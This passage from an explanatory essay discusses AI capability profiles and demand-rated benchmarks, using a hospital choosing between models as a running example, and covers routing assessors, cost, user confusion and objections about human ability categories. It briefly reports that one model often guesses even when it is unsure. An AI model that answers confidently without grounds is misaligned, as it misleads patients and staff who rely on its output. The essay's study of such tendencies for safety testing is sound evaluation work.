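The hospital can't yet say yes to Model B, though. If a letter goes wrong whenever any one of the five abilities fails, and the failures are independent, B would get about 96% of the most demanding letters right. To keep failures below 1 in 1,000, a model would need to be more than four levels above the demand on every ability. For understanding the record, that means an ability above 7, but the questions only go up to about 5, so no profile based on them could support such a claim. The hospital would have to test B on its own records, but the profile would still have saved it from having to test A.

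An assessor could also rate each request as it arrives, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, and send it to the most suitable model, or to a person if the predicted chance of success is too low. This would help with the supply officer who asked a summary tool to add up spare parts, because the software would detect that the request needed arithmetic even if the officer didn't think of it as a new use. But if such requests were as unfamiliar as a new benchmark, then in about a quarter of comparisons between a request that fails and one that succeeds, the assessor would give the failing request the higher chance of success.

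Some requirements concern what a model tends to do. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, often guesses, and a model could guess even when it knows it is unsure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring such tendencies, which it calls propensities, as well as capabilities. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of Zhou's co-authors calls this extension particularly exciting and discusses its use in safety testing. The hospital could add a maximum guessing rate to its table.

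### Cost, confusion and human categories

A profile takes more work to produce than a single score. Someone has to run each new model on thousands of questions, and a buyer has to rate its own tasks. But many buyers can share one model's profile, and the question ratings remain valid when the model changes. Zhou and colleagues obtained nearly the same profiles with far fewer questions. Training an assessor on the demand ratings took about 4 seconds on a laptop, while training the language model it was compared with took 300 hours on a specialised chip.

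Tests of agents are more expensive because they may need browsers, code repositories and protected environments. *PACE* (2026) proposes estimating their results from a carefully chosen set of ordinary questions. This makes sense if both kinds of test draw on the same abilities, but it would miss a fault in the agent's software. The hospital can use cheap estimates to draw up a shortlist, but it still needs the larger number of trials to approve a model for its wards.

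Morris and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may also confuse people. An ability of 4.3 sounds as if the model can handle everything up to level 4, and a radar chart with 18 spokes is hard to read. They suggest teaching the public about uneven capabilities and designing interfaces that explain them, such as a tutorial that shows users a model failing at something. Most users don't need to see the profile. The hospital's purchasing team can study the table, and a nurse needs only the instruction based on it, such as "count the tablets yourself".

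A profile can mislead even people who understand it if the model performs differently for them than it did in testing. A doctor who writes vague requests may get much worse results than the testers did. Morris and colleagues propose measuring the unevenness that users encounter and comparing it with the benchmark results. A large difference would suggest that users need help or that the benchmark doesn't resemble their work.

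The most serious objection is that profiles borrow human categories, because it concerns whether the scores mean anything. Morris and colleagues warn that a list of human abilities may overlook skills that people don't have. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming. People program by planning and using practised routines, while a model may succeed by matching patterns it has seen before. If so, an employer who set a high minimum for planning could reject a model that programs well. An employer could also accept a model that lacks social understanding, because it may pass tests of that ability if similar questions were in its training data.

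Zhou and colleagues reply that they didn't copy the structure of human intelligence. They count two abilities as different if some tasks could need a lot of one and little of the other, whether or not the two are correlated in people. They left out some standard human categories, such as processing speed, and expect to add new ones as AI changes. Their strongest argument is that the scales predict how models will perform on unfamiliar questions, which would be impossible if the categories were meaningless for machines.

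That argument holds for the models and text questions tested, though less well for the reasoning models. It doesn't show that a minimum for any one ability is necessary, since an assessor can make good predictions from several overlapping ratings even if some of them don't correspond to a real ability. An employer can check a minimum by trying a few rejected models on the actual job. If they do it as well as the models that passed, either the minimum is too high or a machine doesn't need that ability to do the job.
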